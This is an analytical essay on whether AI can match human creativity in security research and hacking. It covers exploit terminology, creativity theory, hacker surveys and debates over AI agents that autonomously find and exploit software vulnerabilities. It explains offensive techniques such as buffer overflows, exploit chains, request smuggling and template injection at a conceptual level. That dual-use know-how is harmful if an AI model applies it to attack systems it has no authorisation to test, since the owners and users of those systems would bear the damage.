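# Whether generative AI can match human creativity in security research and hacking

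## What counts as creativity in security research

Vulnerability research is the search for flaws that let someone break the security of software. Software companies employ people to do it, criminals and intelligence services do it for their own ends, and "bug bounty" programmes pay outsiders for the flaws they report. People who do this work are called hackers, security researchers or, when a client pays them to attack its own systems, penetration testers. AI systems have also done this work since 2024. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools and acts on the results over many steps. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, concludes that by October 2025 such agents could discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention.

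Lbath and colleagues rate these systems by autonomy, on a six-level scale that follows the levels of driving automation. At the top level, the agent picks its own targets and works through many of them over long periods. The scale doesn't measure originality, so an agent could reach the top by finding many instances of a mistake that people have understood for decades. Whether generative AI can match human creativity in hacking is therefore a separate question from how much it can do alone. Answering it requires an account of what human researchers do and which parts of that work are creative.

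### The basic terms

Suppose a small program displays photographs. Each photograph file contains a title, and the programmer has reserved 64 bytes of memory for it. The program copies the title into that space without checking its length, so a longer title overwrites whatever the program stores in the adjacent memory.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone break its security. If the software's makers don't know about the flaw when somebody finds or uses it, it is also a *zero-day*. Vulnerabilities that share one kind of mistake form a *bug class*. This one is a buffer overflow; in another class, programs keep using memory after freeing it. An *exploit* is code or input that turns a vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants, here a photograph whose overlong title makes the viewer run the attacker's instructions.

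Getting from the flaw to that effect usually takes several steps. The overflow alone may let the attacker change only a few bytes next to the title. A small capability like this is an *exploit primitive*, and exploits are made of such primitives. *Mitigations* are built-in defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. One common mitigation loads the program at a different memory address each time it starts, so the attacker can't know in advance which address to target. An attacker who finds a second flaw that reveals an address can combine the two into an *exploit chain*, several flaws or primitives that together achieve what none does alone. If the method of revealing the address also works on many other programs, it is an *attack technique*, a reusable method of attack.

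### How human researchers work

Security research begins with choosing a target. *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), by Daniel Votipka and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews to derive a common process of vulnerability discovery for testers, who examine software before its release, and hackers, who examine it afterwards. The same group's *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) closely studies one part of that process, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without being given an explanation. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* proposes adding a deliberate step to Votipka's process for choosing which software to examine. The choice matters because skilled researchers have limited time.

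The researcher next guesses where the target might be weak. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security professionals, most of them penetration testers, with an average of nine years' experience. Those who tested websites worked through checklists, partly with automated tools, and also explored by hand, following what they called intuition. When questioned further, much of this turned out to be a mental model of how the system should behave, which the tester then tried to violate. For example, a tester might work out which customers of a web shop may see which orders, then log in as one customer and request another's order. Other guesses came from the feature itself. Several interviewees were suspicious of file uploads because programmers often get them wrong, and one described looking at a feature and wondering "could it be implemented weirdly". For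 the photo viewer, the guess would be that the programmer forgot to check the length of the title.

Testing a guess often gives an ambiguous result. A tester who alters a request and gets an error back may have found a vulnerability, triggered a working filter, or hit a harmless bug. Happe and Cito also describe the opposite case, where a request that should have failed succeeds and returns data that might or might not belong to the user who asked. The testers compared each result with what they had expected and examined any differences for something exploitable.

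Happe and Cito's interviewees attributed their intuition to experience from earlier assignments, years of programming, and capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), where contestants solve constructed security puzzles to reveal secret strings. They disagreed on how much of it people can learn. One held that nobody is born a super hacker, while another said that the best testers among his peers had behaved like hackers since kindergarten. Happe and Cito warn that their subjects may find flaws in certain places mainly because they look there. The sample is also limited as evidence about creativity, because a penetration test usually lasts five to ten days, which leaves little time to invent anything. Only one of the twelve interviewees mentioned fuzzing, the practice of running a program on large amounts of generated input to find new flaws.

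Building an exploit requires another kind of knowledge. Thomas Ptacek, who worked for fifteen years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, recalls in the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that elite exploit developers learned the memory layouts of font libraries in minute detail. They did this because, once they had corrupted a program's memory, font code happened to give them the control they needed to make an exploit reliable.

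A working exploit can also be the start of the next investigation. James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which sells web-testing tools, divides his research into coming up with ideas, evaluating them, turning them into working attacks, and following up on the results, according to PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026). The Risky Business interview *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026) presents the follow-up as the most powerful part. This fits what the penetration testers told Happe and Cito about surprises, except that Kettle follows them for months and across many targets. The obvious places to look for creativity are therefore the guess and the follow-up, though a hard exploit can also take a lot of ingenuity.

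### New and valuable

Psychologists mostly define creativity as requiring both originality and effectiveness, a definition Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012). Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the 2012 article remains the most-cited paper in its journal, and that researchers have found it difficult to turn the definition into a score.

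In hacking, effectiveness is the easier of the two requirements to check. For example, one can test whether the photograph makes the viewer run the attacker's instructions. The requirement still excludes a lot of work. Lbath and colleagues point to the large numbers of invalid reports that software maintainers receive, and a report of a flaw that doesn't exist isn't creative research, however ingenious it is.

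Originality is harder to establish. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and also H-creative ("historical") if nobody has had it before. Someone who works out an attack unaided, unaware that a stranger did so last year, has been only P-creative. Telling the two apart requires a record of what people have already thought of, and in hacking that record has large gaps. A researcher whom Ptacek consulted told him that a lot of technique isn't documented at all. Many flaws also stay private. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. A finding that is new to the published literature may already be known to an intelligence agency. A language model's training data may also have contained the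 idea, in which case the result is not even P-creative.

Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea arises. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, and finds things that style's rules allow but nobody has yet produced. *Transformational* creativity changes one of the rules. Chemists assumed organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry that the old rule had excluded. Transformational creativity is the most admired, but Boden holds that the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory.

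She repeats AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against "the superhuman human fallacy", the habit of declaring AI a failure because it cannot equal the greatest human achievements. Most people can't equal them either, so anyone claiming that AI does or does not match human creativity in hacking needs to specify which humans they mean.

### Four levels of novelty

Boden's categories cover poems and molecules as well as software. For comparing results in hacking, a scale with four levels is easier to apply.

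The lowest level is a *new instance* of a known bug class, such as the photo viewer's overflow or any other buffer overflow that nobody had noticed. Finding one may take great skill, but textbooks already describe this kind of mistake. The same find would have ranked far higher in the 1990s, when Ptacek describes a scramble to understand the first exploits for stack overflows, which are buffer overflows in the part of memory where a program keeps track of its running functions. People huddled round terminals at conferences, explained the basics to each other and passed round a manual on analysing Unix crashes.

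The next level up is a *new combination* of existing details. Ptacek's example concerns Rails, a widely used framework for building websites in the Ruby programming language. Rails applications accepted input from visitors in a data format called YAML, and the code that read YAML would create any kind of Ruby object the input described. By creating the right objects, an attacker could chain together their start-up code until the server ran the attacker's own instructions. All three details had been there for a long time before somebody combined them about a dozen years ago. By Ptacek's account, the result was weeks of disruption for everyone who depended on Rails.

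A *new technique* gives attackers something they can reuse. One example is a new trigger for a known attack, the desync attack or request smuggling, which is Kettle's speciality. Many large websites have a front-end server that passes visitors' requests to a back-end server over a shared connection. If the two servers calculate different end points for a request, the leftover text runs into the next visitor's request, and an attacker can use this to steal passwords. The trigger is the oddity in a request that causes the mismatch. Kettle's *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* reported new forms of the attack that worked despite six years of attempted fixes and exposed tens of millions of websites through the infrastructure companies Akamai, Cloudflare and Netlify.

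The highest level is a *new class*, the first description of a kind of mistake that developers can make in many programs. Template injection is a nearly clear-cut example. Websites commonly build pages by filling a visitor's details into a template, and if the visitor's text becomes part of the template itself, the server may execute it. James Kettle's speaker profile for the Black Hat security conference lists template injection among the novel techniques he developed. "Class" is a better word than "technique" here because the kind of mistake was new, as well as the way of exploiting it.

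The wording can also overstate novelty. Kettle describes the findings in *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* as "several novel classes" of desync attack. One could defend that description, since a defence against one kind of mismatch may not stop another. But the underlying mistake, two servers measuring the same request differently, was already familiar, and Black Hat's later *James Kettle* profile credits his own earlier research with popularising it. On the four-level scale, the findings count as new techniques. Boden's own categories raise the same problem. Any change to the rules, however small, permits something previously impossible, so she sees no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it, and somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

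Everyday usage is even looser. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), a survey from a company that runs bug bounties, says in one place that 71% of hackers found a new vulnerability in the past year, and in another that 71% encountered a new vulnerability *type*. These claims are at opposite ends of the scale. Academic publishing doesn't enforce the difference either. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that a paper on attacks can often establish its contribution by applying a known technique to a new target. The word "novel" in a title or press release is therefore weak evidence of where the work falls on the scale.

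Human experts may rarely reach the upper levels, judging by a count from machine-learning research, a neighbouring field. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had 24 experts design experiments on hard open-ended problems and sorted their final submissions on a similar scale. Of these, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components, and 8% changed a component's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the 540 labelled submissions by AI models. This is only indirect evidence about hacking, and the set-up left limited room for invention because each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single processor. But if hacking is at all similar, an AI system that never produces a new class is no different in that respect from nearly every human professional.

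The levels are not necessarily in order of difficulty for machines. In 2009, Boden thought combination was the easiest form of creativity for people and the hardest for AI to model. A computer could generate endless combinations, but it lacked the broad knowledge of the world needed to pick out the valuable ones.

### Three positions

Three positions on AI and hacking divide the field. The first is that AI can't match human hackers' creativity. This view draws on how hackers see their own work. In a Bugcrowd survey, 95% of hackers considered hacking an art form, and HackerOne's *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018) defines hacking by the enjoyment of "creatively overcoming limitations"; both companies sell access to human hackers. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, also expected human intelligence to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. The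 second position, held by Ptacek, is that most exploit development isn't new science, so AI can take over the bulk of it without being especially original. The third is that AI can produce original work itself. Kettle, in *Can AI do novel security research?*, says he has built a system that does. Both he and Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, a post for the same company as Kettle's, treat inventing techniques as a harder test than finding bugs. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much of human hackers' work goes beyond new instances and new combinations, and whether a model can arrive at techniques that nobody has written down. It is also about what counts as creativity, specifically whether a result qualifies if it came from large-scale search, and whether AI should be compared with a working professional or with one of the few people who have opened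 up a new class.

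## The case that human hackers' creativity is out of reach

Many hackers have said that AI will never match their creativity. Bugcrowd regularly surveys the hackers on its platform, and its *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2023* (2023) drew on 1,000 responses from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made generative AI widely available. When asked whether generative AI would eventually replicate the human creativity of hackers, 72% of respondents said no and 28% said yes.

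Of the same hackers, 45% said AI would never outperform them, but 21% thought it already did and another 34% expected it to within five years, which makes 55% in all. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% must belong both to this 55% and to the 72% who thought AI would never match their creativity. The two views are consistent if most successful hacking doesn't depend on creativity, which is close to Thomas Ptacek's position.

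### What the surveys measured

Help Net Security's *Generative AI outperforms hackers but not their creativity* blurs the question that Bugcrowd asked. It first describes the 72% as confident that AI cannot "replace" human creativity, and a paragraph later as thinking that AI cannot "replicate" it. AI could replace hackers' creativity without being creative, for instance if it made that creativity unnecessary by trying millions of dull ideas and finding the same flaws. To replicate it, AI would have to do something creative itself. Bugcrowd asked about replicating, but did not specify whether equally original results would be enough or whether AI would have to reach them as a person does.

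The answers had barely changed a year later. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2024* (2024), which had almost 1,300 responses, 30% believed that AI would eventually replicate hackers' creativity and 22% believed that it outperformed them. Changes of one or two points could be due to chance in samples of this size.

The 2026 edition gives no new figure for creativity, so it is unknown whether 72% would still say no to the creativity question. Bugcrowd compared answers to five questions across years in 2024 but only four in 2026, leaving out creativity. In 2026 it surveyed over 2,000 hackers and found that 82% used AI in their hacking, up from 64% in 2023, and that 27% thought AI outperformed hackers.

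Bugcrowd also appears to have attached one of its 2023 figures to the wrong question. Its press release *71% of Hackers Believe AI Technologies Increase the Value of Hacking* (2024) gives 21% as the share who believed this in 2023, which implies a rise of 50 points in a year. Bugcrowd used the 21% again in a post about the 2026 edition and called the change since then the starkest of the past three years. The mistake probably comes from two charts in the 2023 report, one on whether AI outperforms hackers and one on whether it increases the value of hacking, which show identical results (21% yes, 45% no, 34% in the future). These results match the report's text on outperforming. They can't be right for value, because the report's headline figure is that 91% thought AI had increased the value of hacking or would do so, and 21% and 34% add up to only 55%. Help Net Security reported at the time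 that 64% thought AI had already increased it. If that figure is right, the rise from 2023 to 2024 was 7 points.

Bugcrowd sells access to human hackers, and the people it surveys earn money through it, so both benefit when customers believe that human creativity is irreplaceable. In July 2026 the company also launched an AI tool that tests websites continuously, paired with on-demand access to human testers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026). In its own announcement, Bugcrowd reserved for people the work that needs "genuine adversarial creativity", meaning complex flaws in business logic, exploit chains and zero-days. This split between machine and human work matches the split between two of the company's products.

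The respondents were also not mainly elite researchers. In 2023, 62% of them were under 25 and only 29% hacked full-time. Bugcrowd later recalled that they described using language models to read code, vary their test inputs and draft reports, and that none described AI finding the bug. Their answers are reasonable evidence that AI could do little for a working hacker in 2023, but they are not enough to support an opinion about what AI will ever do.

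### The version worth testing

The view is easiest to defend if one accepts that AI is good at finding bugs. In Root Evidence's 2026 essay *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher*, an author who entered the field around 2000 accepts that AI models are finding serious flaws in widely used software that people had missed for years. The author doubts only that AI will reliably discover entirely new attack techniques, "at least before humans do".

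The essay argues from history that automation has taken over techniques people had already invented, while the difficult work shifted to other problems. Around 2000, small groups of researchers found nearly all website vulnerabilities by hand, with a browser and a few short scripts. One example is SQL injection, in which a visitor's input becomes part of a command to the site's database. Researchers then wrote up such attacks, trainers taught them, and companies built scanners that found the vulnerabilities automatically. Memory corruption followed the same pattern. Programmers knew that writing too much data into a space in memory could crash a program, but this was only a bug until somebody worked out how to use it to take control.

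On the four-level scale of novelty, the argument is that machines will find new instances and perhaps new combinations, while people will keep finding the new techniques and new classes. Some well-known hackers expect roughly this. Aaron Guzman, a hacker who became head of security for Cisco's network products, told Bugcrowd for its 2026 edition that AI alone won't replace the creativity needed to find novel attack paths. Nahamsec, another hacker, expected AI to shorten the time from an idea to an attack rather than produce brand-new tricks.

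The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scanner applies rules that people wrote and so could never have got ahead of them. Extending the pattern to language models requires showing that they are similarly limited, and there are three arguments that they are.

### Models recombine what people have documented

A language model learns about hacking from what people have written, and its output recombines that material. An original attack contains something that no recombination would yield, so a model can't produce one.

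Nerdwell, a hacker with twenty years in cybersecurity, argued in Bugcrowd's 2023 edition that AI is very good at applying well-known solutions to well-known problems, while human brains are wired to find novel solutions to novel problems. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave a similar reason for their advantage over AI, saying it "relies on known information".

An experiment from that year seemed to support them. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Richard Fang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities that were already public. The agent exploited 87% of them when given their published descriptions, but only 7%, or one in 15, without the descriptions. GPT-4 was evidently far better at exploiting a known flaw than at finding one.

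That gap has since closed. Ptacek writes in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that by early 2026, Anthropic's own researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities, giving it files to start from but no descriptions of flaws. The 7% was also a poor measure of creativity, because a flaw that takes skill to find without a description may still be a textbook mistake. The later result has the same limitation. It refutes the claim that models can't find flaws by themselves, but it doesn't show that they can invent techniques.

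The premise that all of a model's material comes from its training data is only partly true. Ptacek agrees that training has given frontier models the complete library of documented bug classes. But an agent also runs the software it is attacking and reads the results. If a server responds to a strange request in a way nobody has recorded, the agent has a new fact to work with, just as a human tester would.

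A bigger problem for the premise that originality goes beyond recombination is that the Rails attack was a recombination and was still highly disruptive. Even the stack overflow, which began a field, can be described as a recombination. Programmers already knew that overlong data overwrote neighbouring memory and that the stack holds the address a function returns to. The attack combined these facts by overwriting that address with one the attacker chose. Defenders of the premise would have to identify ideas that no combination could reach, which is hard because the ingredients of almost any idea are easy to see once somebody has explained it.

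Those who think human creativity is out of reach can still cite Margaret Boden's point that combining ideas is easy for a computer but choosing among the combinations is hard. Choosing is easier in hacking than in poetry, because a program can automatically check whether an attempt succeeded and discard the failures. But the check can't supply ideas, so if a model keeps returning to familiar ones, the check will only show which of those work. The recombination argument therefore doesn't establish a barrier in principle, but it gives a reason to expect that models will be conventional.

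### The best technique was never written down

The objection Ptacek takes most seriously came from the person he calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows. Ptacek had circulated his forecast among veterans before publishing the essay with Erin Ptacek on 30 March 2026 (date and co-author: Jericho, 2026, *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*). None of the veterans disagreed with its direction. This researcher agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in more or less everything, but regarded these zero-days as variations on well-documented themes and saw it as an open question whether agents could reproduce any of the technique that nobody has documented.

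The full argument is that top researchers rely on unpublished methods, that models learn methods from published text, and that models can't work out the missing ones for themselves. If all of that is true, humans will remain the best in the field. The researcher left the last step open, so the claim is more careful than the one 72% of hackers endorsed.

Some parts of the field probably leave more technique unwritten than others. Katie Paxton-Fear, who teaches bug bounty hunting online as InsiderPhD, told Bugcrowd that most top bug bounty hunters want to share what they know. Secrecy makes more sense where an exploit loses its value once the software's makers hear of it. Unwritten methods also tend to get written down eventually. The Root Evidence essay describes how standards groups, courses and conference talks turned "tribal knowledge" about attacking websites into something anyone could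 learn, and once a method is public, later models can learn it too. The human advantage would then last only as long as people kept inventing methods faster than they published them.

Models may also learn from things other than descriptions of methods. For example, much of what elite exploit developers knew about font libraries is implicit in the libraries' code, which an agent can read. Ptacek argues that when the source code is secret, agents can reason directly from the machine instructions.

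The person who first devised an unpublished method had no description of it either. In an example from Bugcrowd's 2026 edition, the hacker sw33tLie noticed what looked like server errors during a hacking competition. His teammate bsysop analysed them while a third member, godiego, tried to exploit them by hand, and they realised that the errors came from a previously unknown vulnerability. With no documentation to consult, they experimented until they could access sensitive data. Nothing in this account rules out an agent doing the same, though somebody first had to suspect that the errors were more than glitches.

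The argument also has a problem if it is meant to be about creativity, because a researcher who uses a secret method learned from a colleague has better information than the model but isn't being creative. Ptacek himself lists "who your friends are" among the things that matter in exploit development. The model should be compared with the person who invented the method. A rediscovery test does this by checking whether a model can reach an idea that a human has had but never published.

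Ptacek replies that the most impactful findings of his career tended to be the boring ones. This makes the objection less important to the industry but doesn't answer it, and he concedes that there is still room for human researchers at the very highest level.

### Seeing what the designers took for granted

Every system depends on assumptions its designers never stated. An original attack often begins when somebody notices one of these assumptions and breaks it. According to this argument, noticing one requires a sense of what the designers had in mind and the inclination to work against it. A model has learned from text and code written largely by people who shared the assumptions, so its output will tend to reflect them.

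Hackers' accounts of their work support the first half of this. The penetration testers Happe and Cito interviewed worked this way. Guzman gives an example from hardware, where manufacturers leave the connections they built for testing and debugging in the products they ship, and an attacker can use them. In Bugcrowd's 2024 edition, hackers also credited themselves with trying attacks that sound crazy but turn out to work.

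The claim that models will share designers' blind spots is more doubtful. Paxton-Fear used to build APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and says this lets her see quickly how other people built theirs and how to break them. A model trained on a vast amount of such code might benefit from a similar familiarity with how designers think.

An attacker may not need to know what the designers were thinking, because many assumptions show up in code as missing checks. The designers of Rails had evidently not expected visitors to abuse its YAML input, but an attacker could find the problem by tracing what happens to a visitor's input. Ptacek believes that a frontier model already understands the whole Rails attack implicitly, and that someone would only have to ask it whether an anonymous visitor could run code on the application.

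Ptacek's example shows that the code contained all the details needed for the Rails attack, but it doesn't show that a model would have put them together first. He reports no experiment in which a model found the attack. The attack has also long been public, so a current model may have read explanations of it during training, a case of contamination (the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data).

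Other assumptions don't stand out in code. If a web shop lets one customer read another's order, the program may be running exactly as its programmer wrote it, without crashing. The behavior is a flaw only because of what the shop is for. Bugcrowd assigns business-logic flaws like this to human testers, and the argument is most plausible here. But a language model, unlike a traditional scanner, has read a great deal about shops and customers, and may well know that orders are private. It has more trouble with rules peculiar to one company, though an outside human tester wouldn't know those either without asking.

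### What the view predicts

If human creativity is out of reach, better AI models should find more vulnerabilities without moving up the scale of novelty. Their findings should still be new instances and some new combinations. When work with AI does produce a new technique, the central idea should turn out to have come from a person. A fair test has to allow for how rarely humans themselves reach the upper levels of the scale.

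If unwritten technique is the obstacle, models should fail rediscovery tests even when they have the software, the tools and plenty of attempts, and should succeed only once hints or published work reveal the idea. If the obstacle is designers' assumptions, models should do worst on business-logic flaws and best where a crash or another automatic check reveals success. Bugcrowd's announcement goes further and claims that zero-days and exploit chains are beyond automated tools. The vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found already count against the claim about zero-days.

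The Root Evidence essay predicts that as AI finds the easy vulnerabilities and developers fix them, the remaining ones will be rarer and less well understood, and no scanner, prompt or agent will find them. Its author guesses that clearing the existing backlog will take at least a decade. Whether humans or AI find the difficult flaws would help distinguish this position from the others on AI and hacking, which are equally consistent with a shortage of easy ones.

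The belief that AI will *never* replicate hackers' creativity can't be confirmed by any date, but one good counterexample would refute it. That counterexample would be a technique that specialists accept as new and that a model reached without a person supplying the idea. The Root Evidence author doubts that AI will produce such techniques reliably and ahead of humans, so overturning that doubt would take a series of such cases.

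## The case that most vulnerability research needs little originality

Thomas Ptacek predicts in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that agents will take over most human vulnerability research, even if they never match the best hackers' creativity. He bases this on how researchers find bugs and which software they have had time to examine.

### A search for known mistakes

Ptacek divides bug-finding into pattern matching and constraint solving. Pattern matching means spotting code that makes a known kind of mistake. Constraint solving means working out whether an attacker's input can reach the mistake and achieve anything there. In the photo viewer, the pattern is a copy with no length check. But if an earlier part of the program rejects every file whose title exceeds 64 bytes, no attacker can trigger the overflow.

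Ptacek thinks language models are unusually good at both. They have been trained on a huge amount of source code as well as the documented bug classes, so they can trace how the parts of a large system connect. Because an exploit either works or fails, an agent can test its attempts without help and keep trying indefinitely. He estimates that researchers have spent roughly 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on slow jigsaw puzzles, which agents can now solve.

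Success is easy to test only if the agent produces an exploit to demonstrate the flaw it reports. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, from the Austrian university JKU, points out that this exploit won't work if the flaw doesn't exist. Without one, human reviewers must sort the real flaws from the false ones.

Ptacek argues that even if the work is mostly routine, many flaws were left to find because skilled attention was scarce. The few people who could do this work well chose valuable, high-status targets, above all browsers and phones. Routers, printers and other dull equipment were partly protected because nobody wanted to study them. A criminal who broke into one might collect a ransom, but a reliable attack on Chrome was worth more. With agents, attackers can target everything, including devices that someone has to visit and restart by hand after a fix.

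Ptacek says his most impactful findings tended to be the boring ones. This is one person's recollection, and he doesn't list the findings, but it is plausible because the damage a flaw can do depends much more on where the software runs and what it controls than on how clever the flaw is. One of his examples is a flaw that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini found with Claude in Ghost, a popular publishing system. It was an SQL injection, a type of flaw researchers have long known about.

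### The Bitter Lesson

Ptacek had imagined that a good security agent would need specialised tools, such as fuzzers and code indexers. Carlini did without them and gave a general coding agent nearly the same short request for each source file. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a podcast interview with Carlini partly inspired Ptacek's essay. In that interview, on Security Cryptography Whatever (2026), one speaker laments, "All of the fun problems are gone."

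Ptacek explains Carlini's success by citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. In Ptacek's paraphrase, Sutton reviewed decades of attempts to build human expertise into AI systems and concluded that only the amount of data and computing power had mattered. Ptacek expects that in software security, too, a general model making many attempts would beat tools built on specialists' knowledge.

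*The day after the zero-days* (2026) describes a system built by Niels Provos, a security researcher for thirty years. An ordinary program, not a language model, moves the system's agents through fixed stages of an investigation. Each agent must choose its verdict from a set list, so it can't end the investigation by vaguely declaring that the code looks fine. Provos reports that with this structure GLM 5.1, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), found flaws in a widely used library without human steering. He concludes that finding vulnerabilities is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem".

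Ptacek has since said something similar. In a July 2026 comment that Willison quotes, he said that an open-weight model from 2025 could break into most networks if somebody built the right harness, meaning the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and checks. He was talking about attacking networks, not finding flaws in source code, but his comment still gives human design a larger role than the Bitter Lesson does. That role may not keep many experts employed, however, because Provos has published his system and people who could never have designed it can use it.

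### How original the usual finding is

Provos himself wrote one of the bugs, which makes it a good test of the argument. In 1998 he added networking code to OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review. The code compared two numbers incorrectly for certain values, and an attacker who sent those values could crash the system. Nobody noticed the bug for 27 years, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos found it in April 2026.

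On the four-level scale, this bug is a new instance, since programmers have long known about such faulty comparisons. That fits Ptacek's description of the work. It fits his explanation less well, because OpenBSD had plenty of expert attention, and the experts, including Provos, had missed the problem in that line. Provos later got the same result with his own system, using GLM 5.1 and two Claude models, though reproducing a known bug is easier than finding it.

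Exploits also often reuse known techniques. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes exploits that models wrote for a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. The exploits got past the mitigations through known gaps. Heelan adds that human exploit developers use the same gaps and don't typically invent a new bypass for each exploit. The overall exploit chains were new, but he notes that this was true by definition because the flaw had been unknown.

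Duplicate bug reports are more direct evidence. A contributor to the Linux kernel's security list, posting as wtarreau in LWN's discussion of *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, wrote that the list now gets duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. If strangers with similar tools keep finding the same flaw, finding it can't require much individual insight. Duplicates may also mean that models search in similar ways and miss the same things.

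Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used fuzzer AFL, debated Ptacek on Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026). He guessed that automated tools already accounted for 80% or 90% of the browser flaws being found and fixed. He also said that the AI findings he had seen resembled earlier ones in their targets and types of flaw. The two men largely agree on this point.

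Originality still matters to the field. In the same debate, Ptacek recalled his first commercial penetration test, where he logged in with the first SQL injection he had ever tried. The finding was boring and took no insight from him, but only because somebody had already discovered SQL injection. A single new class of vulnerability can supply years of routine work, so original research may be a tiny share of what researchers do and still make the rest possible.

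### Layered defences and specialist tools

Ptacek reports that a friend at a large software vendor expected layers of defence to keep exploits difficult even once flaws were easy to find. One such layer is the sandbox, which limits what a compromised program can reach. Ptacek replies that for an AI agent, getting through four layers means solving the same problem four times.

*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) supports Ptacek on mitigations that mainly make the attacker's work tedious. An agent can keep improving an exploit a little at a time until it works, however tedious that is. Zalewski thinks attackers can eventually bypass most mitigations with luck or by combining five or ten bugs, but that the extra work is a large part of why exploits became so expensive. Neither he nor Ptacek gives figures for how much agents have reduced that cost.

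Jericho replies that the friend is more or less right about the most advanced memory-corruption attacks but wrong about most others. Sandboxes and hardened memory don't stop an SQL injection that reaches a company's database. He adds that the testers he follows still take over corporate networks with old, familiar techniques. This supports Ptacek's view that ordinary techniques are enough for most hacking, although Jericho calls himself an AI sceptic and doubts the speed of the change. When he asked ChatGPT a couple of years earlier to find simple website flaws in some code, none of the flaws it reported existed, and neither did some of the files it referred to.

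The friend also thought the future would belong to people who could use program-analysis tools and formal methods, which prove properties of programs mathematically. Ptacek says he would be happy to be a little wrong about this, because he finds such tools the exciting part of security research.

Gaynor's *If it could have, why didn't it?* shows why static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, might not be enough to find familiar bugs. A tool with broad rules produces too many false alarms, while one with narrow rules may miss a familiar mistake because a programmer has moved half of the logic into another function. Finding a bug can therefore take judgement even when it belongs to a well-known class. This helps explain why language models find bugs that scanners missed, but it also means that calling the human work "pattern matching" makes it sound more mechanical than it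 was.

Snyk, which sells scanners, argues in *AI vulnerability research* that where a scanner and a language model would find the same flaw, the scanner is still faster and cheaper, though the author expects models to improve quickly. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, is developing a system that combines fuzzers with language-model agents and starts from a single typed command. It is still a proof of concept, but if such systems work, tools such as fuzzers will remain useful and fewer people will need to master them.

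### Limits other than discovery

The Reformed Analyst, a newsletter whose author writes marketing content for security vendors, accepts that models outpace people at recognising known bug classes and connecting information across a large body of code. But it argues that discovery was never the main problem, because companies already had more findings than they could handle. People still have to decide which ones matter and check that the fixes work.

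The security company Wiz, for example, found flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web. According to the timeline that Willison reproduces, Wiz found the first flaw with the help of AI models on 19 August 2026. Within two days it had confirmed that an attacker could take over sites running Drupal and WordPress. It reported the problem on 24 August, and the PHP project released the fix on 21 October, more than eight weeks later.

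Louis Nyffenegger, founder of the training company PentesterLab, divides the requirements for finding a zero-day into expertise, luck and resilience (PentesterLab, 2026). He thinks agents have removed the need for luck and resilience, leaving people to judge which findings matter. He also expects defenders to gain more than attackers, because breaking one link disables an exploit chain and because secretive exploit sellers can't send their code to the best commercial models. That second advantage is shrinking, as PentesterLab reported in a July 2026 newsletter that a harness using a locally run model had found an unknown flaw in the server-management program myVesta within eight hours.

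Zalewski mainly disagrees with Ptacek about how much vulnerability research matters. He says that attackers rarely break into companies through zero-days, and that unpatched software and human behaviour cause more trouble. Ptacek agreed that phishing and careless configuration are more likely to cause a breach. These objections limit what Ptacek's forecast means for security in general, but they do little to weaken his claim about researchers' work.

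### What Ptacek concedes to the sceptics

Ptacek accepts that humans may keep an advantage in undocumented techniques, and he said in the June debate that he doesn't expect a model given some code to come up with a new bug class. This is in tension with his use of the Bitter Lesson. If data and computing power are all that matter, larger models should eventually master the undocumented techniques too.

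But in the debate he said that top researchers are no more capable than other engineers, and that they owe their position to having been admitted to the field and having had the time. He suspects that many attacks remain undeveloped because nobody could spare the months needed to test them. One candidate is the side-channel attack, which infers secrets from indirect signs such as how long a computation takes. With agents to do the testing, far more people could pursue such ideas. On this view, scarce attention has also held back new techniques and new classes, and agents could produce more of them even if every initial idea came from a person.

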